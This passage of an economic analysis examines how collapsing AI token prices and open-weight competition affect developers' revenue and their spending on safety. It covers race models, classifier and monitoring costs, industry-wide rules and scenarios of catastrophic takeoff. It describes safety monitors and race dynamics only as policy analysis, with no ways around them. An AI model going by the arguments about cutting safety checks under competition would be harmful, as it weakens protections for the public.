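That marketplace attracts people who want open-weight models, so their share there is higher than in the whole market. Fortune (2026) reports that start-ups and some of the largest American companies are quietly adopting Chinese models to control their AI budgets, though few of Ramp's customers do so.

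The developers of these models, most of them Chinese, earn far less than their American rivals. Stewart gives annualised revenue of $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI, against $4.0 billion for ByteDance, $2.4 billion for Alibaba, $1.8 billion for Z.ai, $1.0 billion each for Moonshot and DeepSeek, and $0.8 billion for MiniMax. China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026) cites a lower estimate of $500 million for DeepSeek. Investors value DeepSeek at $74 billion, so they must expect its revenue to grow substantially.

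A release by Z.ai in the summer of 2026 shows why selling access to a free model is difficult. 张's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？* summarises Epoch AI's account of it. On 26 August Z.ai put GLM 5.3 Flash on OpenRouter at half price and published the parameters. Other companies were selling the model within hours. There were twelve competitors a day later and 26 by 15 September, eight of them cheaper than Z.ai. In 20 days Z.ai's share of the model's tokens fell from 88% to 22%. The number of tokens it served each day fell by 70%, even though total use of the model grew by 17%.

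In the worked example, a company had three or six months before a rival matched its model. Z.ai had a few hours, because its rivals were selling the same model and had paid nothing to develop it. Z.ai's gross margin on selling access was 24.6% in the first half of 2026. DeepSeek's gross margin on its V4 models is estimated at 70% to 80%, partly because it runs them efficiently. But gross margin normally excludes the cost of training, which takes more than 70% of DeepSeek's computing, so the high margin does not mean that the company is profitable.

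Epoch AI's account gives four other ways in which Chinese developers earn money:

- **Consumer apps** have huge audiences and few paying users. MiniMax's apps averaged 27.6 million monthly users in the first nine months of 2025, and about 6% paid. The apps earned a gross margin of 4.7%, against 69.4% for the company's sales to developers and businesses. ChatGPT has a similar problem, with about 5% of its users paying in 2025, but its basic paid plan costs $20 a month and Chinese plans cost roughly half that.
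- **Custom systems for companies and governments** made up 74% of Z.ai's revenue in 2025, at a gross margin of about 49%. Each contract needs its own installation and maintenance, so costs grow with sales. Z.ai has deliberately shrunk this business to 13.5% of revenue.
- **Licence fees** would make hosts pay for a model they did not develop. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires hosting companies with annual revenue above $20 million to sign a commercial agreement, and Moonshot has reportedly asked Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of the revenue. Nobody has yet established whether copyright protects a model's parameters, so Moonshot may struggle to enforce the terms.
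- **Other businesses** can pay for the models. Alibaba and ByteDance give a model away and earn from cloud services and advertising.

The last of these lets a company keep giving models away for years. Independent developers may have to charge hosts. Dina (2026), in *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says*, reports that Goldman Sachs says Chinese companies could charge cloud platforms for hosting their models. If they do, every host's costs will rise, and so will the lowest price for older levels of performance.

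### Tokens as a commodity

In one forecast, buyers come to treat tokens from different companies as interchangeable, developers earn little, and the profits go to chip makers or to companies that build products on the models. Kharazian has compared tokens to a commodity, citing Ramp's falling prices, and Woolf's argument that rival models are close substitutes supports this view. The strongest evidence is GLM 5.3 Flash, whose price and developer's share collapsed as soon as many companies could sell it.

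Chip makers and data-centre owners already receive most of the money. Anthropic spent 58% of its third-quarter revenue on computing and infrastructure. There is less evidence that application companies will keep the savings from cheaper tokens, and their customers, who can also see that AI has become cheaper, may push for lower prices.

Solar modules are the closest precedent for competition among AI companies, because hundreds of companies sold nearly identical modules and most of the largest ended up losing money. Their polysilicon suppliers also overbuilt, and polysilicon prices fell further than module prices. AI's suppliers are in a stronger position for now because few companies can make advanced chips and memory. If chips became plentiful, most of the gain would go to AI's customers, as it did in solar.

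Frontier models are also less alike than solar panels. A buyer can compare two panels by their watts, but two models with similar benchmark scores can perform very differently on a particular company's work. A commodity market is therefore more likely for older levels of performance, which several companies offer, than for the newest.

### A few surviving companies

Another possibility is that most developers run out of money and the survivors raise prices. The memory chip industry shrank from many makers to three, and prices rose steeply when AI created a shortage. Fast-growing spending on computing makes this outcome more likely for AI. Anthropic is also counting on a lasting lead. By Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, the company's core plan is to use AI to improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails.

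PitchBook calculated that, to justify an earlier valuation of $965 billion, Anthropic would need gross margins of 40% to 50% and revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. That revenue is five to seven times its annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If the average price of a token halved every year until 2030, the company would have to sell roughly 80 to 110 times as many tokens to reach it. Before the share sale, Tully put the expected valuation at about twice the $965 billion that PitchBook used.

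Prices have already recovered in a few cases, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash after their promotional launches, but such increases are hard to sustain while customers can switch easily.

The bankruptcy of an open-weight AI developer would remove less supply than bankruptcies did in memory chips. A failed memory maker's plants closed or passed to a rival, leaving fewer competitors. An open-weight developer's published models would stay available, and any host could keep selling access to them, so the market would lose only the developer's future models. A drop in the number of developers could therefore raise the price of better models, but it would hardly raise the price of performance that open-weight models already offer.

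Google, Meta, Alibaba and ByteDance are also unlikely to leave, because they can pay for AI out of their other businesses. An AI company that falls behind can recover quickly, as OpenAI did when it replaced the disappointing GPT-6 Sol after one week, while a memory maker that falls a generation behind may need a new plant costing billions of dollars. The independent developers seem likely to consolidate, but three companies seem much less likely to control the supply, as they do in memory, as long as the larger AI companies keep competing.

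### A premium for the newest model

In the remaining forecast, the newest model sells for much more than it costs to serve, while competition brings the price of older levels of performance down to cost. PitchBook (2026) argues that Anthropic is winning on value instead of price. According to Kharazian, optimistic investors expect better models to keep earning more. Aubakirova and colleagues also expected closed models to stay ahead in reliability and performance while open-weight models competed on cost.

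As of 2026, closed models still account for most of the spending on OpenRouter but a minority of the tokens. Flagship models' list prices hardly changed, while cheaper models lost most of their list price. The cost of a new capability falls fastest soon after the capability appears.

Lab-grown diamonds show the same split. Small stones already sell for close to what they cost to make, while margins on larger ones are still shrinking. But a grower can make large stones for years with the same reactors. An AI developer has to spend hundreds of millions of dollars or more on each new model to keep charging a premium, and may have only weeks to earn the money back.

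The biggest difference between AI and all three precedents is how quickly models are replaced. A solar factory or a memory plant makes much the same product for years, so its owner can recover the cost slowly. Fable 5.1's own maker released a cheaper equivalent in three weeks. Fast replacement keeps tokens from becoming a complete commodity, because there is always a newer model that some buyers prefer. It also means a company can sell the world's best model at a high margin and still not recover what it spent.

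A slower pace of releases would make recovery easier. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to jointly slow the development of the most advanced models, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported him. Their stated concern was the risk from AI. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will not slow down alone. If the companies did agree, each new model would keep its price premium for longer, much as producers' agreements protected margins in older industries. The price of matching older models' performance would probably keep falling anyway, because companies hosting open-weight models can compete without new releases.

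## What falling prices do to spending on safety

AI companies pay for safety work out of the same margins that must cover the cost of training, so falling prices could reduce spending on it. The effect depends on the kind of work, because some checks get cheaper as token prices fall, while others still need people.

### Three kinds of safety cost

Safety spending covers alignment and safety research, testing, monitoring and safeguards. These costs grow in different ways:

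- **Fixed costs** stay the same however many tokens a company sells. They include research and the tests that a company runs before it releases a model.
- **Computing costs** grow with the amount of inference. Automatic filters that read requests and answers belong here, and so does software that monitors AI agents.
- **Staff costs** grow with the number of users and problems. People look at the cases that software flags, answer complaints and deal with incidents.

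Suppose a company sells 100 trillion tokens a year at $10 per million. It spends $50 million on research and testing, its automatic checks add 5% to the cost of serving, and its staff review a million conversations at a cost of $10 each. Better software and chips then cut the cost of serving each token by 90%, the company lowers its price by the same percentage, and customers buy ten times as many tokens.

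| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $1 |
| Tokens sold | 100 trillion | 1,000 trillion |
| Revenue | $1,000 million | $1,000 million |
| Cost of serving | $500 million | $500 million |
| Research and testing | $50 million | $50 million |
| Automatic checks | $25 million | $25 million |
| Human review | $10 million | $100 million |
| Safety spending as a share of revenue | 8.5% | 17.5% |

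Automatic checks still take 2.5% of revenue, but human review now takes 10% instead of 1%. The company could hold its review budget at $10 million, but its staff would then see one conversation in 100,000 instead of one in 10,000, a drop that the budget alone would not show.

A tenfold rise in human review is probably an overestimate. Agents use far more tokens per task than chatbots, but a longer task doesn't always create more cases to review. Each case may still take longer to check, because agents act as well as talk.

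The example also assumes that the price fell because costs did. If a company instead halves its price by accepting a lower margin and sells twice as many tokens, its revenue stays flat while its serving cost doubles. Automatic checks are still the same share of cost, but their share of revenue doubles.

Testing is a fixed cost for each model, so a developer pays it again with every new one. OpenAI and Anthropic together released at least five models in September 2026. Incident response also has a minimum size, since keeping one person on duty around the clock takes more than four full-time staff. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on their safety practices, the Chinese developer Z.ai reported having such a roster. A small developer needs roughly the same roster as a large one, so it spends a larger share of its revenue on it.

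### The race to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition could reduce safety. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each other team, where e measures how much a team minds losing. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

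Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and one team considers cutting its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which gives

s = μ / (e × n)

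or full safety if this is above 1. The table gives the resulting probability of disaster for μ = 1.

| Teams | e | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In a model of an AI race, risk rises with the number of teams and with how much they dislike losing. When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by its dislike of losing, so a leader that is barely ahead takes almost no precautions. Frontier AI companies publish their benchmark scores, and their leads have recently lasted weeks.

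The model does not include prices, but a price collapse probably raises e. Coming second is worth less if the second-best AI model sells for little more than the cost of serving it.

The model's main weakness is that it assumes the race ends once, with one winner. Companies that sell tokens overtake each other repeatedly, and their customers can leave after an accident. The model fits better if AI that improves AI gives its owner a lead that nobody can close, which resembles the plan that Mowshowitz finds in Anthropic's filing.

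In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) make a similar argument about ordinary commercial competition. Testing takes time and money, so if being first brings an advantage, each company gains by testing less than its rivals. When they all do this, none gets ahead and their products are riskier. A price war also hurts all the companies in it, but it helps their customers.

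Askell and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption may be wrong, because a later entrant can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. Frontier models lose half their share of revenue on OpenRouter in about twelve weeks, so being first doesn't bring a lasting advantage. But this rapid decline also means that if rivals release their models on schedule, a company that delays its own by four weeks for more tests loses about a fifth of that model's lifetime sales.

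*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested the idea on people playing a race game. Players who had fallen behind chose the unsafe option more often, and players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. A game is weak evidence of how a company with lawyers and regulators behaves, but the result suggests that trailing companies deserve at least as much attention as the leader.

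### When cheaper computing makes a race safer

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, studied how the price of computing affects safety in a race. In their model, a company divides its computing between performance (Xp) and safety (Xs):

p = B × Xp^β

s = A × Xs^α × p^(−θ)

Here p is the system's performance and s is the odds that the company avoids a disaster. A and B are constants, and α and β measure how quickly extra computing improves safety and performance, respectively. The number θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance improves.

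Doubling both kinds of computing multiplies s by 2^(α − θβ). Among equally matched companies, cheaper computing therefore makes a disaster less likely only if θ is below α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and the odds of avoiding a disaster start at 9 to 1, a 90% chance. After ten doublings of both kinds of computing, that chance is 98% if θ is 0.5 and 61% if θ is 1.5.

So people who accept the same model can still disagree about whether cheap AI will help or hurt safety, because they assume different values of θ and there is no agreed value.

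Jensen and colleagues also find that a large enough subsidy to one company makes a disaster very unlikely, because a company that is far ahead can be careful without losing its lead. A wide lead has the same effect in Armstrong's model. But a wide lead would be bad for buyers. Alcoa, which had no American rival, stopped cutting prices once it had built a market.

### Buyers who pay for reliability

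Customers may reward safety, which would push against these pressures. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one AI provider that sells to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with chatbots. A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

c = a + b / n^β

The second term is the cost of accidents such as bad legal advice. This cost falls as the amount of safety training data, n, grows. A firm that invests in safety lowers its costs and takes sales from its rivals. Each firm therefore invests more than would maximise the industry's joint profit, so here competition raises safety spending.

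The provider has a weaker incentive because it receives only the part of the benefit that it can negotiate in fees. If $10 million of safety training would save its customers $15 million, and the provider captures half of that saving, it earns $7.5 million and loses $2.5 million on the training.

In this model, cheaper tokens should strengthen the case for fixed safety spending, such as training. Accidents grow in proportion to tokens, so when use grows tenfold, the same training prevents ten times as many accidents. The case for human review weakens as tokens get cheaper.

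Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and counts only harms that cost the firm money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that many harms fall on third parties, such as the victims of fake intimate images, and that companies have less reason to prevent these harms. Demand from buyers probably protects spending on reliability much more than spending on reducing risks to the public.

Governments can make safety risks expensive for the company that takes them. In June 2026, days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security. Losing a few weeks of a flagship model's sales costs far more than most safety tests.

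### Filters at a twentieth of the cost

Automatic checks have become much cheaper relative to the models they check. Anthropic found that using one of its small models to screen requests to a larger one added about 25% to the cost of inference. Its first specialised filters, announced in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added 23.7%. By January 2026 a new version added about 1%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

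The saving came from checking in two stages. A very cheap first check screens every exchange by reusing calculations the model already did to write its answer, and only suspicious exchanges go to a more expensive filter. For illustration, if the first check costs 0.5% as much as serving an exchange, the second costs 50%, and 1% of exchanges reach the second, the total is 0.5% + 1% × 50%, or 1% of the cost of serving. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper behind the new version, reports a 40-fold saving compared with a single filter that reads every exchange in full.

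For the example company, with $500 million of serving costs, this improvement would cut the cost of filtering from about $119 million to $5 million. Cheaper inference alone would have left the filters at 23.7% of serving costs, since they run on the same chips as the model. The new version also refused 0.05% of harmless questions, down from 0.38%, which removes another commercial reason to go without it.

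Other kinds of monitoring still cost a lot. OpenAI said in August 2026 that its new safety monitoring added about 20% to its computing (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). At that rate, monitoring would cost the example company $100 million, as much as its human review would cost after the price fall.

Cheap inference could also take over some of the human review. At $1 per million tokens, a model can read a 10,000-token conversation for one cent, against $10 for a person. People would still have to check the model's judgement, but they could check a sample. Estimating a 1% error rate to within 0.2 percentage points takes about 9,500 random cases, whether the company handles ten billion conversations or a hundred billion. A sample of that size will usually miss very rare and serious cases, so sampling works better for measuring a filter's error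 rate than for catching every incident.

### One rule for every company

A rule that applies to every company can protect safety spending from price competition. Suppose two companies host the same model at a cost of $1.00 per million tokens, and one adds safety checks that raise its cost by 20%. It needs to charge $1.20 to cover its costs, so its rival can charge $1.19 and take its customers. If a rule makes both run the checks, the price settles at $1.20 and neither loses customers to the other for running them.

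Buyers pay for the rule through higher prices, but not much. A 20% increase would undo about four months of price declines, based on Zhu's central estimate of how fast quality-adjusted prices fall. A company would hardly need the rule to adopt a filter that adds 1% to its costs. Askell and colleagues likewise expect companies to cooperate more readily when they would lose little if a rival cheated.

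A rule would have to cover the hosts of open-weight models as well as the developers, because hosts have thin margins and each one decides which checks to run.

Slowing the race is harder than sharing the cost of checks. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies during a "takeoff", the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, companies that race finish the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. When all three are held to the same limit on the share of computing they use for capability research, the takeoff takes 69 months and the risk falls to 4.1%.

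These inputs are scenario assumptions, not forecasts, so comparing the policies is more useful than looking at the risk level under each one. Requiring every company to use 25% of its computing for safety, five times the model's starting share, cuts the risk only to 53.6%. If one company slows down alone, it achieves much less than a common limit would, because its rivals slow down only partly.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe (2026)*, which models two profit-seeking firms, adds that better safety research isn't enough by itself. Both firms might still race even if safety could advance almost as fast as they can develop AI.

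In September 2026 six American technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. The accord has no penalties and doesn't limit speed, so in Gan's model it doesn't slow the race. It may still help with the narrower problem of price competition if its audits make all the signatories pay for similar checks.

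Rules on computing would also affect token prices. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking extra safety computing from customers with taking it from capability research. In the main scenario, taking it from customers lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, but it leaves fewer chips to serve them, which would make tokens more expensive while chips are scarce.

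Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a rule that would lower prices. In their example, capability research drops from 66% of a company's computing power to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers. Serving customers could have used at most 34% before, so the supply of tokens would rise by at least half. Companies would have to disclose how they use their chips. Dean and Larsen think company logs alone would be too easy to manipulate, but that stronger audits could keep the error to about 6%.

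Without verification, such a rule could fail in the same way as the Chinese solar companies' promises not to undercut one another.

### What companies are known to spend

No major AI company publishes a full safety budget. Epoch AI divides the costs of Anthropic and two Chinese developers into research computing, other computing, staff and other expenses, with no separate line for safety.

The best figure on safety's share of AI research covers one week at one company. Anthropic used about 6% of its research and development computing for safety work between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The estimate comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes that developers report such shares regularly and says the company plans to let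 outside evaluators verify them.

That share puts a rough upper limit of about $600 million, or 3.5% of revenue, on Anthropic's spending on computing for safety research in the third quarter. This is 6% of the $9.9 billion it spent on computing and infrastructure, and the true figure must be lower because much of that computing served customers. The limit excludes staff and the filters that run on customers' requests. If Dean and Larsen's 6% error refers to all of a company's computing, it is as large as the entire safety share, so their audits could verify a big cut in capability research but not a small change in safety research.

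*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* instead counts publications, using a model to sort them by title. This method counts a short blog post the same as a long project and leaves out monitoring, so it is a poor measure of spending.

Some safety money comes from outside the companies' token business. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit linked to OpenAI, has committed $25 billion to health and to "AI resilience", which includes independent testing and safety research. It promised to invest at least $1 billion of this in the year from March 2026 but has not said how it will divide the money between health and AI resilience.

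The Future of Life Institute's safety grades suggest that money only partly explains the differences between companies. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. Mistral and DeepSeek, which earn far less, failed. But so did xAI, and Alibaba got a D− despite its large cloud and retail businesses.

### A shelved model and a dropped promise

AI companies' decisions in 2026 are mixed evidence. In September, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not meet the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported. OpenAI had also paused some frontier training in August, while Anthropic saw no need to pause.

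Anthropic had already dropped its best-known safety promise, a hard commitment in its 2023 policy to stop training stronger models if it could not put the required safeguards in place. According to Huxiu's *Anthropic研究员放弃股权辞职* (2026), the company removed the commitment on 24 February 2026, explaining that the boundaries had proved vaguer than expected and that a rigid pause was unworkable. Huxiu notes that Anthropic had signed contracts for at least 14.8 gigawatts of computing within eleven months, which would make any pause very expensive.

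OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own, and some of the revised pledges depend on what competitors do. OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team in February, the third safety team it had disbanded in two years.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, called it by far the most responsible company but argued that no company could keep its safety commitments under this much competition. This is one person's opinion, though he acted on it by resigning before any of his shares vested.

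The timing suggests that cheap tokens did not cause the retreat. Anthropic dropped its promise months before the price war began, and OpenAI shelved its model in the middle of it. Competition over capability and the cost of long computing contracts explain the broken pledges better. The price war may still affect budgets later, since companies plan their spending well ahead.

### Two grades for a diamond

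Diamond grading is a check that originally depended on skilled people, and its cost did not fall with the price of the stones. A jeweller paid roughly $1,700 to $2,050 for a one-carat lab-grown diamond in 2020 and $207 by early 2025. The Gemological Institute of America charges at least $110 for a grading report on a coloured lab-grown stone. A fee of that size would have been about 6% of the wholesale price in 2020 and more than half of it in 2025.

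GIA used to give colourless lab-grown stones detailed grades for colour and clarity. It now classes them only as Premium or Standard, for $15 a carat, according to its price list from April 2026, *Laboratory-Grown Diamond Services* (2026). For $8 a carat, it also checks batches of stones against set criteria with its own technology. It still issues full reports for coloured lab-grown stones.

Cost was probably not the only reason. Growers have become good at making nearly colourless stones, so fine grades are now less useful to buyers. But the outcome is what we would expect from the human-review example. The check survived the price collapse by becoming simpler and more automatic, and buyers now learn less from it. A two-level grade does little harm for a ring, where the worst result is a slightly tinted stone. Losing detail would be worse for an AI model, because the details of a test show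 which dangers it covered.

### Solar modules that break more often

Solar module tests give better evidence of how a price war affects quality. Kiwa PVEL, an independent laboratory, exposes modules to heat, damp, mechanical stress and hail, and its staff watch the factory make the samples. The share of manufacturers with at least one test failure has risen steadily.

| Year of report | Manufacturers with at least one failure |
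|---|---|
| 2021 | About 50% |
| 2024 | 66% |
| 2025 | 83% |
| 2026 | 87% |

The figures up to 2025 come from PV Tech's *Record 83% module test failure in Kiwa PVEL’s 2025 Module Reliability Scorecard* (2025), and the last from Kiwa PVEL's *Exploring the Rise of PV Module Failures and Their Potential Causes* (2026).

These percentages make modules look worse than they are, because manufacturers submit several designs and are counted if any one of them fails a single test. In 2026, 61% of designs had a failure. If every manufacturer had submitted two designs that failed independently at that rate, 85% of manufacturers would have had at least one failure. Kiwa PVEL has also added a test for ultraviolet damage, which gives each design another chance to fail.

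Some of the failures are still serious. In the 2026 tests with 45-millimetre hail, 61% of modules with two sheets of 2-millimetre glass broke, compared with 7% of those with thicker glass. Thin frames also made breakage more likely. Among manufacturers, 45% had at least one module whose layers came apart badly, and TaiyangNews' *PV Module Failures Increase Under Mechanical And Environmental Stress Tests* reports that this problem had tripled in a year. Kiwa PVEL attributes it mostly to materials and how factories bond the layers.

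The price war probably explains part of the rise. Thinner glass and frames use less material, and a June 2025 PV Tech headline attributed falling quality to producers' cost cutting. The largest jump in the table, 17 percentage points, came in 2025, after module prices had fallen by about 62% in two years. But failures were already rising before the war began in 2023, so manufacturers' earlier move to thin glass must have contributed.

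Meanwhile the modules improved on measures that buyers can easily compare. pv magazine's *Module reliability scorecard reveals widespread quality risk* (2025) reports higher energy yield per watt and better resistance to one kind of electrical degradation. Under price pressure, manufacturers seem to have maintained data-sheet figures while cutting back on strength, a weakness that buyers notice only after a hailstorm. AI companies face a similar temptation, since customers see benchmark scores at release and may not see a safety problem for months.

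Solar buyers can limit the damage by using independent tests to find the sturdier modules. Kiwa PVEL sells subscribers its results for more than 300 designs, and manufacturers allow it to name almost 200 of them.
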